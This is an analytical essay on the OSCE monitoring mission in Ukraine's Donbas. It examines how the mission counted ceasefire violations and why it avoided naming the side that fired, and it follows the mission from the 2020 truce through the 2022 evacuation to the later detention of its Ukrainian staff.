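More sensors would mean more recorded violations, and the mission already had more than it could analyse. It documented over 1.5 million between 2016 and 2021, according to Friedrich and Mackiewicz. Governments, research centres and newspapers treated its reports as the most reliable source on the fighting. The figures showed fairly well when the fighting grew or died down, but they were a poor guide to its severity, and the mission would not say who was shooting.

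### From an explosion to a number

The Minsk agreements did not define a ceasefire violation, so the mission wrote its own counting rules. It told monitors to record "what they heard and saw", which, according to the OSCE study, meant counting explosions and weapons fire. It trained them to tell one weapon from another, and later opened a training centre in Kramatorsk.

On 11 August 2016 a patrol in government-held Avdiivka, north of Donetsk, heard 25 explosions and numerous bursts of small-arms and heavy-machine-gun fire. The daily report placed the sounds three to five kilometres away, between south and south-east, which is an area of a little over six square kilometres. The opposing trenches around Avdiivka were close together, so an area that size could contain positions of both armies.

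A monitor who sees a flash can use the delay before the bang to work out how far away it was, since sound travels about a kilometre every three seconds. If monitors only hear the bang, they have to judge the distance by ear, and wind or buildings can mislead them.

The patrol in Avdiivka called its 25 explosions "undetermined" because it could not tell whether it had heard guns firing or shells landing. Other entries were more precise. On 2 October 2014 monitors near Shchastia, in the Luhansk region, reported incoming sniper shots from a ridge and, later, outgoing machine-gun fire. Outgoing fire starts near the place named, so if one army holds that place, the word "outgoing" nearly identifies the side that fired. But undetermined explosions remained common to the end. Over the weekend of 10 to 12 December 2021 the mission recorded 30 explosions in the Donetsk region and could classify only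 four, three as airbursts and one as an impact, according to Ukrinform's *OSCE SMM records over 800 ceasefire violations in eastern Ukraine over weekend* (2021).

All ten monitoring teams sent their observations to the Reporting and Political Analysis Unit in Kyiv, which drafted the daily report. In Vienna, the OSCE's Conflict Prevention Centre and the government chairing the organisation that year checked the draft for clarity and errors. The chair had final responsibility for every report.

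The mission's policy was to corroborate facts directly and through several sources. This worked best for damage and casualties, because a patrol could visit a shelled house the next day, speak to the neighbours and ask at the hospital. A burst of gunfire left little evidence to check later, so if only one patrol heard it, the count depended on that patrol's hearing and honesty.

Most OSCE field operations report once a month, but the mission published a report every day from 14 April 2014, which let the public follow the war in close detail. Its weekly reports had more analysis, with maps of hotspots and statistics on violations, but only the participating States received them, so the public got raw numbers without much help interpreting them. SCEEUS wanted the mission to publish the weekly reports, and suggested that about three analytical reports a week could replace the daily ones when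 fighting was light. Even according to the OSCE study, a large mission may not be able to analyse and corroborate everything within a day.

### The yearly totals

| Year | Recorded violations | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 316,397 | 864 |
| 2017 | 401,336 | 1,100 |
| 2018 | 312,544 | 856 |
| 2019 | 299,633 | 821 |
| 2020 | 134,767 | 368 |
| 2021 | more than 58,000 (estimate from partial figures) | more than 150 |

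The OSCE study gives the yearly totals of violations up to 2019, including an incomplete count of 78,211 for 2015. SCEEUS and Härtel and colleagues give 312,554 for 2018, but the study's five-year sum of 1,408,121 is correct only with the lower 2018 figure. The 2020 total comes from the mission's annual report, as reported by the Kyiv Post.

The estimate for 2021 combines two published counts. OstroV's *OSCE SMM records almost 49 thousand facts of violations in Donbas* (2021) reports 48,749 violations between 27 July 2020 and early August 2021. About 5,200 of those occurred in 2020, leaving about 43,500 for the first seven months of 2021. According to an OSCE status report, the mission recorded another 14,655 in the four weeks to 12 December. The true total must be higher than the estimate because the counts omit late summer and much of the autumn.

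The sharpest change came on 27 July 2020, when a new truce began. The mission had recorded an average of 623 violations a day that year before the truce, and it recorded 33 a day afterwards. The pandemic had cut patrols by about a quarter, but if the count had fallen in proportion, it would still have been around 460 a day. Nearly all of the fall must therefore have come from a real drop in violations.

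The truce gradually lost its effect in 2021. In December the average number of violations a day was about five times that of a year earlier, according to Ukrinform's *OSCE*, which quotes Mikko Kinnunen, the OSCE's envoy to the talks. In the four weeks to 12 December the mission recorded an average of 523 violations a day, not far below the level before the truce. Over the next four weeks the average fell to 209.

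### What counted as one violation

On 21 July 2019, the first day of an earlier truce, the mission recorded 75 violations by four in the afternoon. The OSCE listed three explosions, 21 projectiles in flight and 51 shots of machine-gun and small-arms fire. Each counted as one violation regardless of how much harm it could do, so a shell added no more to the total than a rifle shot.

The 48,749 violations in the year after July 2020 included 13,975 explosions (only 29% of the total), at least 25,005 bursts of fire, and 188 illumination flares, which soldiers fire to light up the ground. The number of bursts depended partly on how soldiers fired their weapons, since ten short bursts counted as ten violations and one long burst counted as one.

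SCEEUS warns that the mission could count one shell as several violations if more than one monitor or sensor detected it. The mission's categories made double-counting easier, because one shell can produce a muzzle flash, a visible projectile and an explosion. How often the mission double-counted is unknown.

Training exercises inflated the total too. On 18 December 2021 the OSCE (2021) reported 270 violations in the two regions and assessed 144 of them, just over half, as live-fire training. The sides had agreed in 2016 to stop such exercises near the contact line, so the mission had grounds to count them. But a newspaper that reported only the total of 270 ceasefire violations would have made the fighting seem much heavier than it was.

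Daily figures could change sharply, and readers could not tell why from the total alone. In the Luhansk region, the count of violations rose from eight in one reporting period to 599 in the next, according to the OSCE (2021) summary of 13 December. The second period was longer because it covered a weekend, but that explains little of the increase. A serious clash or a large exercise could have caused it.

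The mission listed explosions separately and tracked violations involving heavy weapons that the sides should have withdrawn. Either series is a better measure of danger than the headline total of ceasefire violations, but the press usually led with the total.

### How uneven coverage distorts the count

The mission could count only the violations that its patrols and equipment detected. Suppose each side commits 1,000 violations in a month, and the mission detects 60% of those by side A but only 20% of those by side B. It would record 600 violations by A and 200 by B, so A would appear three times as aggressive even though both committed the same number.

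Suppose the mission installs cameras and raises its coverage of one side from 40% to 60%. If that side commits 1,000 violations both before and after the change, the recorded number rises from 400 to 600. A newspaper would report a 50% increase, although the actual number of violations is the same. A side can therefore appear to get worse by letting monitors in, or to improve by turning them away.

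The mission could not measure what share of violations it detected, because nobody knew how many it had missed. It therefore could not correct its figures by dividing each count by the detection rate. Rates also varied with the weapon, the weather, the time of day and the distance to the nearest patrol.

Coverage in the Donbas was uneven. In late 2020 the mission had 19 cameras in government-controlled areas, four in areas held by the armed formations and four between the two sides, according to an OSCE report quoted by SCEEUS. The armed formations had refused to help install more. SCEEUS adds that combatants may have partly known the patrols' patterns, so soldiers could have waited for monitors to leave.

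A camera in a government-held village could record a Ukrainian gun firing as well as a shell arriving from the other side. The mission also published its totals by region, and each region contained both armies. Uneven coverage therefore distorted comparisons between places more directly than comparisons between sides. It affected comparisons between sides when readers inferred responsibility from the location of violations.

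### Why the mission did not name the side

The mission's mandate did not forbid attribution. It required monitors to establish the facts of specific incidents, which include who fired a shell. But the OSCE study treats refraining from attribution as a duty of impartiality and recommends it to any similar mission. By January 2022 the mission's own leaflet read, "We do not conduct investigations, but report on facts."

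Verjee and Sticher blame a mandate that was not robust enough and the need for Russia's consent to every renewal. The mission's leaders could expect trouble at the next vote if a report blamed Russian-backed gunners for a massacre. Swissinfo's *No peace without oversight*, which includes an interview with Sticher, says the mission lacked the authority to assign blame.

Lack of evidence was another reason for not naming the responsible side. A patrol that could not tell a gun firing from a shell landing could not say which side had fired. But this cannot explain a general policy of not naming the side, since the evidence was sometimes very good.

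The mission did report by side when control of the territory made responsibility obvious. In 2018 it found 3,818 weapons in breach of the withdrawal lines, 57% of them on the separatist side and 43% on the government side, as Härtel and colleagues report. It also listed who controlled the areas where it met restrictions. A parked howitzer almost always belongs to the side that controls the area, whereas a shell lands in territory that the side firing it does not control.

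### What readers could infer

In a June 2019 summary, the OSCE (2019) reported fresh craters and damage to houses "due to shelling in Pikuzy" but did not say who had fired. A reader who knew that the armed formations held Pikuzy would probably suspect the Ukrainian army, because soldiers rarely shell houses in their own territory. A full report that gave the direction of fire would strengthen or weaken that suspicion.

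The direction of fire alone may not show which side fired. In another invented case, a mortar bomb lands in a government-held village three kilometres west of the contact line, and the crater indicates that it came from the east. If the mortar has a range of seven kilometres, its crew could have been three to seven kilometres away, on the far side of the line, or less than three kilometres away, on the government side. The bomb's angle of impact, the type of mortar, or a second patrol that heard it fire may help to distinguish between these possibilities. An error of ten degrees in reading the crater would shift the estimated position of a mortar five kilometres away by almost 900 metres.

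Many readers of the mission's reports attributed violations themselves. Härtel and colleagues mention InformNapalm, a Ukrainian volunteer group that added its own experts' interpretation to data and images from the reports. Such work could be valuable, but the people making the attributions often openly supported one side, and a Russian official could dismiss InformNapalm much more easily than the OSCE.

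### The argument over attribution

Verjee concluded in 2022 that the inability to attribute violations and the failure to respond to them had substantially weakened the monitoring. In 2025, he and Sticher called the lack of attribution a fundamental weakness. They argued that it made it harder for outside governments to punish violations and let those governments choose which ones to criticise. Western states mostly condemned violations by the separatists, while Russia and its allies emphasised Ukrainian ones. Criticism from a violator's own supporters would have carried more weight, but they seldom offered it, and reports that did not name the responsible side made it easier for them to stay silent.

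Verjee and Sticher want any new mission in Ukraine to have explicit authority to attribute violations publicly whenever possible. They argue that ambiguity would encourage both armies to cheat. Their argument is most convincing when applied to a side that wants to keep its partners' support. Ukraine depended on Western governments, so a clear finding against one of its brigades might have had consequences. Russia already denied taking part in the war and would presumably have denied any finding against it too.

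The first argument for restraint in assigning blame is the monitors' safety. Buchanan, Clayton and Ramsbotham write in *Ceasefire monitoring* (2021), which summarises four workshops with more than 200 practitioners, officials, researchers and other participants, that the safety of monitors and their informants often depends on a sense of neutrality. For example, a villager who tells a patrol where a mortar stood may be in danger if the next day's report blames the unit living in his street. They add that an emphasis on punishing transgressions can make the parties dangerously defensive and less committed to the ceasefire.

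Buchanan and colleagues report that workshop participants disagreed about whether accurate reports of violations could restrain a party that feared a reputation as the aggressor. They conclude that, to have this effect, information usually has to lead to political, economic or reputational damage that outweighs the gains from cheating. In South Sudan, where even serious violations had no meaningful consequences, monitoring appeared to have done little to change the pattern of violence.

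Buchanan and colleagues propose that monitors observe and report, while a separate body decides whether an incident was a violation and how to respond. One of the experts they cite also favours "tactical" ambiguity, which gives that body some freedom over which violations to make public. The rules themselves should be clear. In the Donbas, by contrast, the rules were vague, the mission published thousands of incidents indiscriminately, and no separate body had the power to decide who was at fault.

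Verjee and Sticher also want a joint commission where representatives of both sides can deal with violations directly, so the remaining disagreement is whether monitors should publicly name the responsible side. Sticher told Swissinfo that both parties have to accept the framework, including how it defines and handles violations. Russia would therefore have to agree in advance to a procedure that could lead to a finding against it.

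Uneven coverage creates a further difficulty that neither camp addresses. In the illustration above, a mission that attributed every violation it detected would have publicly blamed side A, the more open side, 600 times and side B 200 times for identical conduct. A mission could avoid this by publishing no tally by side, or by attributing only a small number of serious incidents that investigators can examine closely. The second option is better because it still produces findings where they matter most. But a side could escape those findings by keeping investigators away, so the mission would need a rule that counts a refusal of access against the side that refuses.

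### Ukrainian charges of bias

The mission's wording led many Ukrainians to think it was biased. In its reports, it used terms such as "the sides" and "armed formations", and described shelling by the compass direction it came from. Leaving Russia out fitted Moscow's claim that the conflict was a civil war. Härtel and colleagues write that the OSCE had little choice but to follow instructions to report neutrally, but that doing so repeatedly angered the Ukrainian public.

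SCEEUS makes the most serious complaint, pointing out that the mission's reports never said explicitly that Russia's army and weapons were in the separatist areas. The European Court of Human Rights' later findings support this criticism, though its judges could draw on far more evidence than patrol notes.

A dispute in October 2018 showed how a cautious statement about evidence could mislead. The American magazine *Foreign Policy* quoted deputy chief monitor Alexander Hug as saying that the OSCE had not seen direct evidence of Russian involvement in eastern Ukraine. The magazine later removed the remark, explaining that it "did not convey his intended view", according to Härtel and colleagues. The article appeared on 25 October. Two days later, the mission lost a drone that was following a night convoy near the Russian border. The convoy had no visible markings, so it may not be direct evidence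 of Russian involvement, but it was still cause for concern.

SCEEUS recommended that the reports make clear when a lack of unequivocal evidence did not mean that nothing had happened. It also wanted the mission to highlight equipment that was not in the Ukrainian army's inventory. The second change would have been sensible, because monitors can report that Ukraine has never owned a weapon without guessing who drove it there, and they can apply the same test to equipment on both sides of the line.

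The separate OSCE mission at two Russian border crossings had a similar problem. Its former chief, Paul Picard, said his observers had seen people in camouflage without insignia cross the border, and that these people called themselves volunteers. Härtel and colleagues write that the Kremlin nevertheless used the mission's reports to support its claim that no Russian soldiers or weapons were entering Ukraine.

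SCEEUS blamed part of the reticence on the filtering of information between monitors and published reports, and wrote of "political censorship and self-censorship" in organisations that work by consensus. The suspicion is reasonable because Vienna cleared every report, but SCEEUS's recommendation does not cite a finding that Vienna removed, and self-censorship would leave no trace. Publishing more of the raw material, as SCEEUS proposed, would have let outsiders check for filtering.

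Other accusations concerned individual monitors. The OSCE dismissed several who attended a separatist fighter's wedding in 2016, and another lost his post in 2019 after expressing anti-Ukrainian views. These cases revealed some monitors' sympathies and added to the existing distrust of Russian staff. They do not show that the reports were slanted, because several colleagues and staff in the Kyiv office would have had to overlook the bias.

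Some Ukrainian media also claimed that the mission recorded only the Ukrainian army's offences. Härtel and colleagues call such stories distorted. The mission in fact attributed most weapons violations in 2018, and the great majority of restrictions on its monitors' movement, to the separatist side. Ukraine's share of the weapons violations may even be overstated, because monitors could inspect government-held areas more easily.

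The Ukrainian government's complaint was more moderate. It generally welcomed the mission but wanted more reporting on religious communities, freedom of expression and access to Ukrainian-language media in the occupied areas. Fifteen of the mission's first 23 thematic reports did deal with human rights and the hardships of civilians. But people in the separatist areas were often afraid to speak to monitors, so the worst abuses were probably among the hardest to document.

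### Complaints from Russia and the separatists

The Russian side seems to have complained less about the mission's wording, probably because it contained little about Russia, and more about what the mission did. Moscow accused Ukrainian staff of passing information to Kyiv and objected that drones flew without prior agreement from the "people's republics".

The armed formations could have made a stronger case for bias by pointing to the mission's equipment. Most of the cameras stood on the government side, and the satellite images came from Western suppliers. A separatist commander might reasonably have worried that the monitors would see more of his forces than of his enemy's, or that Kyiv would get to see the images. But the armed formations had themselves blocked additional cameras in their areas, so they could hardly cite the lack of cameras there as proof of bias.

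Both sides quoted the mission's reports when they accused each other of breaking the Minsk agreements. This is weak evidence that the mission was fair, because a vague report is easy for everyone to quote. Criticism from both sides would also be weak evidence, since an organisation that both criticise may still be harder on one of them.

### Impartial methods and equal blame

A mission is impartial if it applies the same rules to everyone, even if the results are very unequal. The mission followed this principle when it reported on weapons and restrictions, and it published figures that were plainly worse for the armed formations. It also treated both sides alike when it reported on shelling, by naming neither as responsible, so readers who knew little about the war could easily conclude that the two were equally to blame.

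Hug told the news site *Ukrainska Pravda* in February 2017 that both sides were violating the ceasefire, regardless of who provoked whom. He was right that Ukrainian forces fired too, but his statement does not show which side fired more or which was the attacker. The mission's coverage was too uneven to answer the first question reliably, and answering the second required much more than counting violations. The mission could have warned readers more often that its totals did not answer either question.

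### Whether neutral wording kept access open

The main practical defence of the mission's language is that it let monitors keep working on both sides of the line. They had to ask commanders for safe passage and for local truces so that crews could repair pipes and power cables. A commander might have been less willing to guarantee a repair crew's safety if the mission had just reported that his battery had shelled a school. *Localized Ceasefires*, a paper on such truces, lists the mission's limited ability to assign responsibility among the issues it examines.

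The mission kept a presence in Donetsk and Luhansk until 2022, but its neutral wording did not get patrols past the checkpoints in the south or stop soldiers from firing at drones. Some evidence also suggests that it could have risked being more direct. In 2017 it publicly blamed members of the Donetsk "people's republic" for threatening a patrol at Yasynuvata, and the Luhansk one for shining a beam into a camera. It was not expelled for either statement, but both accusations were minor compared with accusing Russia, which held a veto, of shelling a town.

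The mission could probably have named the responsible side in its clearest cases. After a mission drone filmed a missile launcher firing at it in June 2018, the OSCE published the launcher's location but left readers to infer who had fired. Naming the armed formations would have given governments a finding to quote and made it harder for Moscow to treat responsibility as an open question, even though it would have told specialists nothing new.

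## What the monitoring changed and how the mission ended

The monitors could not enforce the ceasefire and could affect the fighting only by watching it, reporting on it and talking to the people responsible. The sharpest fall in firing came in July 2020, more than six years into the mission.

### The truce of July 2020

The sides had recommitted to the ceasefire many times before, and each time firing dropped quickly and then gradually rose again. On the first day of the July 2019 truce, the mission had recorded only 75 violations by late afternoon, but the average for that year was still 821 a day.

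On 22 July 2020 the Trilateral Contact Group agreed on additional measures to strengthen the ceasefire, starting just after midnight on 27 July. The mission recorded about 8,000 violations in the two weeks before the measures began, up from about 5,200 in the previous two weeks, according to an OSCE status report. On the first day of the truce it recorded 111, all in the Donetsk region (OSCE, 2020). In the 24 hours to the evening of 5 August it recorded none in either the Donetsk or Luhansk region, for the first time since it began counting systematically (OSCE, 2020).

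| Period | Recorded violations per day |
|---|---|
| Two weeks to 12 July 2020 | about 370 |
| 13 to 26 July 2020 | about 570 |
| 27 July 2020, first day of the truce | 111 |
| 28 July to 5 August 2020 | about 16 |
| 27 July to 31 December 2020 | 33 |
| 8 to 21 February 2021 | about 146 |
| First two weeks of September 2021 | 273 |
| Four weeks to 12 December 2021 | 523 |
| Following four weeks | 209 |

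Civilian casualties also rose to 11 in August 2021, the most in any month since the truce began, according to Mikko Kinnunen, the OSCE's envoy to the talks (Ukrinform, *Number of ceasefire breaches in Sep up 30% against Aug*, 2021).

By late December the mission had counted 98,299 violations since the start of the truce, according to Ukrinform's *OSCE SMM records almost 800 ceasefire violations over four days*. About half had occurred in the previous five months. Roughly 5,200 were from 2020, which leaves about 93,000 for 2021, well above the minimum of 58,000 that partial counts give. Even so, the mission recorded less than a third as many violations in 2021 as in 2019.

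On 22 December 2021 the negotiators expressed their "strong determination" to keep to the July 2020 measures, Ukrinform reported. Firing fell again, to a four-week average of 209, but those four weeks include nine days before the meeting and the holidays after it.

### Why the mission cannot simply take the credit

The mission hardly changed when the truce began in July 2020. It had 721 monitors on the first day, about as many as before, and 720 the following February, by which time firing had more than quadrupled from its average over the first five months of the truce. The orders that soldiers received did change overnight, and both chains of command evidently could restrain their troops when they wanted to.

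An interviewee told Friedrich and Mackiewicz that Russia often stepped up military activity before the Minsk negotiators met. The increase in July 2020 fits that account, but the mission's totals do not separate one side's fire from the other's. If the account is right, some of the declines after an agreement occurred only because Russia stopped the military pressure it had applied to get that agreement.

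The mission may still have helped indirectly. A commander who orders his men to stop firing wants to know whether the enemy has stopped too, and the mission was the only body reporting from both sides of the line. The head of the mission also led the security talks in Minsk. Truces might have been rarer or shorter without the monitors, but the Donbas had no long period of fighting without them to use as a comparison.

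Comparing places also would not show whether the monitors reduced shelling. The mission sent most of its patrols where the fighting was worst, so villages with many monitors would tend to have more shelling even if the monitors reduced it. The extra patrols would also have recorded a larger share of the shelling.

The evidence that monitors reduced the shooting is stronger for the areas close to them. Miller and Liechtenstein (2022) write in *Inside the OSCE's Botched Withdrawal from Ukraine*, an investigation for Politico, that shooting often slowed or stopped when monitors arrived. They give no figures, but the claim is plausible, since a gun crew would not want monitors to see it firing. The crew could also wait until the monitors left, so a patrol might give a village a quiet afternoon without reducing the number of shells that landed there in a week.

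### Local truces for water and power

Water pipes and power lines crossed the front. A repair crew could work on them only if both armies held their fire during the same hours, and each commander needed some assurance that the other had agreed. The mission could talk to both commanders and post a patrol on each side of the front to monitor the ceasefire. Its staff called these arrangements "windows of silence".

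The Council's mandate did not mention such truces. According to *Localized Ceasefires*, a 2025 paper in the OSCE Insights series, they still became critical for repairs and humanitarian access. They grew more important as the mission struggled with its expanding list of tasks, and the paper recommends giving future missions formal procedures for arranging them, with more local ownership. Helga Schmid, the OSCE's Secretary General from 2020, said in a 2022 OSCE statement that the mission had enabled repairs to infrastructure on which millions of people depended.

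These truces are the most convincing evidence that the mission changed conduct, because its work led to the result in few steps. Monitors obtained guarantees, the firing stopped for a few hours, and a crew repaired the pipe. The guarantees sometimes failed, as when a patrol came under fire at the Donetsk filtration station in March 2017, but crews had a much better chance of making repairs with a truce than without one.

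The truces also worked under unusually favourable conditions. Both sides had people who needed the water, neither gave up ground by pausing, and the agreement expired within hours or days. Success in arranging them is therefore weak evidence that monitors could restrain an army that expected to gain from firing. Friedrich and Mackiewicz treat the truces as a notable exception to the frustration that people near the front felt with the mission. Many had expected it to manage the conflict, which it had no authority to do.

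### The withdrawals of February 2022

As Russian troops gathered around Ukraine in late autumn 2021, some governments began pressing the OSCE to plan for a possible withdrawal. Other governments, along with the OSCE's chair and secretariat, wanted to keep the mission or even reinforce it. This account comes from a confidential internal report of September 2022, which AFP obtained in March 2026 and described in *OSCE’s ‘chaotic’ Ukraine evacuation put staff at risk*. According to the report, the mission could hardly prepare and communicate withdrawal plans without exposing itself politically.

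In January 2022, about a month before the invasion, staff received an order to stop planning for an evacuation and destroy the work they had already done, to avoid "creating panic" in Ukraine. News that the monitors were preparing to leave would have alarmed people who lived near the front, but keeping the plan secret did not require destroying it.

The mission's last status report, dated 7 February, counted 689 monitors. Miller and Liechtenstein date the first national withdrawals to 11 and 12 February. The accounts differ slightly on which governments acted:

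| Account | Full withdrawal | Partial withdrawal or relocation |
|---|---|---|
| Miller and Liechtenstein | United States, United Kingdom and Netherlands, among others | |
| AFP, from the internal report | United States, United Kingdom, Canada, Denmark | Netherlands, Sweden |
| IWPR, as of 16 February | United States, United Kingdom, Canada, Denmark, Albania | Netherlands |

The last row comes from IWPR's *OSCE Mission Pulls Staff from Eastern Ukraine* (2022), where sources say the Netherlands moved its monitors to Kyiv-controlled areas. The Americans and the British alone had made up about one in seven monitors the previous summer. According to the internal report, the governments did not co-ordinate the decision with the mission's leaders beforehand.

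On 13 February the OSCE said the mission would continue in all ten cities. The same day Maria Zakharova, the Russian foreign ministry's spokeswoman, said the departures had further inflamed tensions and that someone might use the mission as a "tool" for a provocation, The Moscow Times (2022) reported. By then Russia had more than 100,000 troops around Ukraine.

In the week before the invasion, the mission's daily totals climbed from several hundred violations to well over a thousand, most of them explosions. The monitors were still doing the job the Council had given them, and governments could see that the front was becoming much more violent. But governments could not tell from the mission's counts what Moscow intended. Those that withdrew their monitors on 11 and 12 February had acted before this rise, on warnings from their own intelligence services.

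### The evacuation

Russia attacked early on 24 February. The mission told its staff to shelter or gather at their hubs, and about 14 hours later Schmid ordered the international members to evacuate. The OSCE called the evacuation temporary. Miller and Liechtenstein counted 488 international and 478 Ukrainian mission members at that point.

Staff in central and western Ukraine drove to Moldova and Romania. Those in the separatist-held areas of Donetsk and Luhansk could not safely cross the front, so they had to rely on Russia, the invading state, to get out. They drove through the Uspenka border crossing to Rostov and Sochi, then flew to Turkey. They left 43 armoured vehicles in a railway station car park in Russia. Interfax-Ukraine's *OSCE SMM monitoring teams awaiting withdrawal from Donbas through Russia* reports that the Chief Monitor and his senior managers stayed in Ukraine to oversee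 the rest of the withdrawal. Getting all the international members out took ten days.

The mission also left records behind, including patrol plans, maps, violation reports and some personnel files. Staff wiped some electronic files remotely. The internal report confirms that "vital and sensitive records" remained and warns that their release could lead to the persecution of local employees.

Duncan Spinner, a British former head of operations at the mission, told Miller and Liechtenstein he had realized in 2015 that the mission had no adequate plan for an invasion, and that officials in Vienna resisted attempts to write one. Three other mission members confirmed this. An international staff member said the OSCE also ignored an updated plan it received in December 2021.

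The OSCE's head of communications, Gunnar Vrang, replied that the organisation had responded to the warning signs. Schmid had sent her security team to Ukraine twice in February to update the contingency plans, and on 17 February she warned the ambassadors in Vienna of rising risks. His reply is compatible with the internal report, because if staff had to destroy earlier work in January, the security team had only weeks to replace it. The OSCE told AFP that it has since strengthened its crisis procedures and begun regular simulation exercises.

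### Staff who could not leave

The evacuation order for international members did not cover the 478 Ukrainians. Schmid instructed the Chief Monitor to help them relocate within Ukraine if they asked and it was possible. When a Ukrainian employee in Donetsk asked whether families could follow the convoy in their own cars, the deputy team leader answered that the rules allowed only international members to be evacuated to another country. Elsewhere, dozens of Ukrainians followed the convoys out, without any guarantee of help at the border. Ukrainian law barred men aged 18 to 60 from leaving the country.

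Lisa Tabassi, formerly the OSCE's chief lawyer, told Miller and Liechtenstein that international organisations, including the UN, commonly evacuate only foreigners, but added that the rules leave much room for interpretation and that the Secretary General could decide what help was appropriate. The OSCE's withdrawal from Kosovo had shown the danger of leaving local staff behind. Its monitors left on 20 March 1999 without their local colleagues, some of whom were later harassed, expelled or killed, as were others associated with the mission.

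Vrang said that many Ukrainian members did relocate, some to OSCE premises or in OSCE vehicles, and that others chose to stay for family reasons. He also blamed martial law and the refusal of the authorities in Donetsk and Luhansk to co-operate. These were real obstacles once the war had begun, but before 24 February the mission could have offered staff in the separatist-held areas a chance to move, although doing so openly would have suggested it expected an invasion.

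On 1 March Russian shelling killed Maryna Fenina, a Ukrainian member of the mission, in Kharkiv. She was getting supplies for her family, according to the OSCE.

### Russia's refusal to extend the mandate

The mandate was due to expire on 31 March 2022, and Russia refused to extend it. Under the consensus rule, the mission would end unless every OSCE state agreed to continue it. Russia could therefore close the mission alone, even though it was by then openly invading the host country and the overwhelming majority of OSCE states wanted to keep the mission. Russia had ended the smaller border observer mission in the same way six months earlier, according to *Russia Kills OSCE's Observer Mission on Russia-Ukraine Border* (Socor, 2021).

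The veto would have had the opposite effect if the mandate had run until all 57 states agreed to end it, because Ukraine alone could then have kept the mission in existence. But Russia probably would not have accepted those terms in 2014, and a valid mandate would not have got monitors past Russian troops in 2022.

Later that year, the Russian Mission to the OSCE (2022) called the closure "a natural outcome" of the mission's failure to carry out its mandate. It accused the mission's leaders of refusing contact and dialogue with the authorities in Donetsk and Luhansk unless they declared their loyalty to Kyiv, and blamed this refusal for the deterioration in early 2022. The record does not support the accusation, since the mission had negotiated with those authorities for years over access, captives and repairs. Russia had also agreed to every previous extension.

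Vindobona's *Russia Hides Its Operations in Ukraine From the OSCE* (2022) attributes the refusal to Russia's wish for as little international attention as possible. That may have been a motive, but the international monitors had already left by early March, so the refusal mainly prevented them from returning.

The mission stopped its operational work on 1 April and kept an administrative staff while Poland, which chaired the OSCE that year, looked for a compromise. On 28 April the Polish foreign minister, Zbigniew Rau, announced the closure and said Russia's position had left "no choice".

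Russia's position also led the OSCE to announce on 30 June that it was closing its other office in Ukraine, the Project Co-ordinator. A group of states then paid for a replacement, the Support Programme for Ukraine, without asking the Permanent Council. The Russian delegation complained that only about a dozen states had backed it. Willing governments could thus bypass the veto for projects on territory that Kyiv controlled, but not for monitoring both sides of a front.

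### The detentions and convictions

In April 2022 the authorities in Donetsk and Luhansk declared the OSCE illegal and began detaining the mission's Ukrainian employees. Miller and Liechtenstein count at least six detentions. Three employees remained in custody after another was released, according to Ukrinform's *OSCE SMM member released from militants’ captivity in eastern Ukraine*.

ZMINA's *‘Had they detained foreign nationals, there would have been a greater outcry’* (2026) reports that armed men took Vadym Golda, a security assistant, in Donetsk on 1 April, the day after the mandate expired. They took Maksym Petrov, an interpreter, from his flat in Luhansk on 14 April, and Dmytro Shabanov, another security assistant, from a house in Stakhanov the next day. The captors held all three without outside contact for a long time, and there are accounts of physical and psychological violence.

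That same month the OSCE ended the contracts of its staff in the separatist-held areas, weeks after promising to extend them for a year. Vrang said their association with the OSCE might be putting them in more danger. Former employees disagreed, because they lost their pay and insurance while afraid to leave home.

A court in occupied Luhansk convicted Petrov and Shabanov of treason in September 2022 and sentenced each to 13 years. The charge implied that they owed loyalty to the "people's republic". In July 2024 a court in occupied Donetsk sentenced Golda to 14 years for espionage. Russian prosecutors said he had gathered information in 2021 on industrial sites that missiles later hit, according to The Insider's *Germany, France and the UK demand Russia release three Ukrainian former OSCE* (2026). The court also confiscated 43 of the mission's armoured vehicles, the same number the convoys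 had left in Russia.

The OSCE rejects all the charges. The verdicts are poor evidence of spying, because the courts belonged to the forces that had held the men incommunicado. The mission's purpose was to gather information, so a hostile prosecutor could also present ordinary duties as espionage.

OSCE officials have immunity for their official work, and the organisation maintains that this covers former staff too. But the memorandum that set out the mission's immunities bound only Ukraine. In Donetsk and Luhansk, the men's protection depended on Russia honouring a mandate that it had approved but had just let lapse.

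Russia moved Shabanov to a penal colony in the Omsk region and Petrov to one in the Chelyabinsk region in 2025. In October 2026 it reportedly moved Golda to a prison medical facility in the Tambov region that treats tuberculosis and addiction. His relatives say he has neither, and they last heard from him on 15 October. The OSCE has no independently verified information about the three men's health. It wants access to them for itself and the Red Cross.

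On 12 November 2026 Britain, France and Germany told the Permanent Council that the three men "are not bargaining chips" and demanded their release. The men were still in prison on 3 December, when Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, repeated the demand at the OSCE's ministerial meeting in Lugano, according to h.ua's *Рада міністрів ОБСЄ у Лугано* (2026).

Ievgeniia Kapalkina, a lawyer interviewed by ZMINA, thinks the arrest of foreigners would have caused a greater outcry. The abductions of 2014 support her view. Eight governments had citizens among the captives and pressed for their release, and all the captives were free within about a month. The circumstances were different then, since Russia was not yet openly at war, but a Ukrainian employee also had no government besides Ukraine's to press for his release.

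The OSCE has offered to monitor any future ceasefire, and its leaders visited Moscow in February 2026. ZMINA's *The release of OSCE SMM staff members is a prerequisite* argues for making the men's freedom a condition of new monitoring. The demand is also practical, because a new mission would again need local interpreters, and candidates would know that staff from the last mission were detained.

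### Containment or a violent status quo

The mission's defenders cite its work before 2022. In DW's *OSCE could fulfill potential after Ukraine war* (2022), Schmid says the mission did "an incredibly good amount of work" and served as the organisation's eyes and ears. A stronger claim is that it helped contain the war. The front barely moved for seven years after early 2015, while monitors arranged truces, kept a channel open between the two sides and made it hard for either to launch a large attack unseen.

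Friedrich and Mackiewicz look at the same years and conclude that the mission "inadvertently stabilized a violent status quo". In their view, it substituted for a political process that never advanced, and its presence let governments believe they had dealt with the conflict. They quote a former mission leader who said a ceasefire becomes meaningless once violations are the norm. They also acknowledge the opposing argument that staying in place for so long was the mission's greatest achievement.

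Both views may give the mission too much influence. The front could have stayed still because neither army expected to gain enough from an offensive, or because Moscow preferred to put pressure on Kyiv through the Minsk talks. Monitors who could not get past a checkpoint at Zaichenko also seem unlikely to have stabilised a war between two armies.

Friedrich and Mackiewicz's argument is stronger for foreign governments than for the soldiers at the front. Governments spent years debating how many monitors and drones to send without agreeing on consequences for violations. But they might have been just as passive without a mission, and they would have known less. The European Union kept its sanctions on Russia throughout, so the monitors' presence did not persuade it that the conflict was over.

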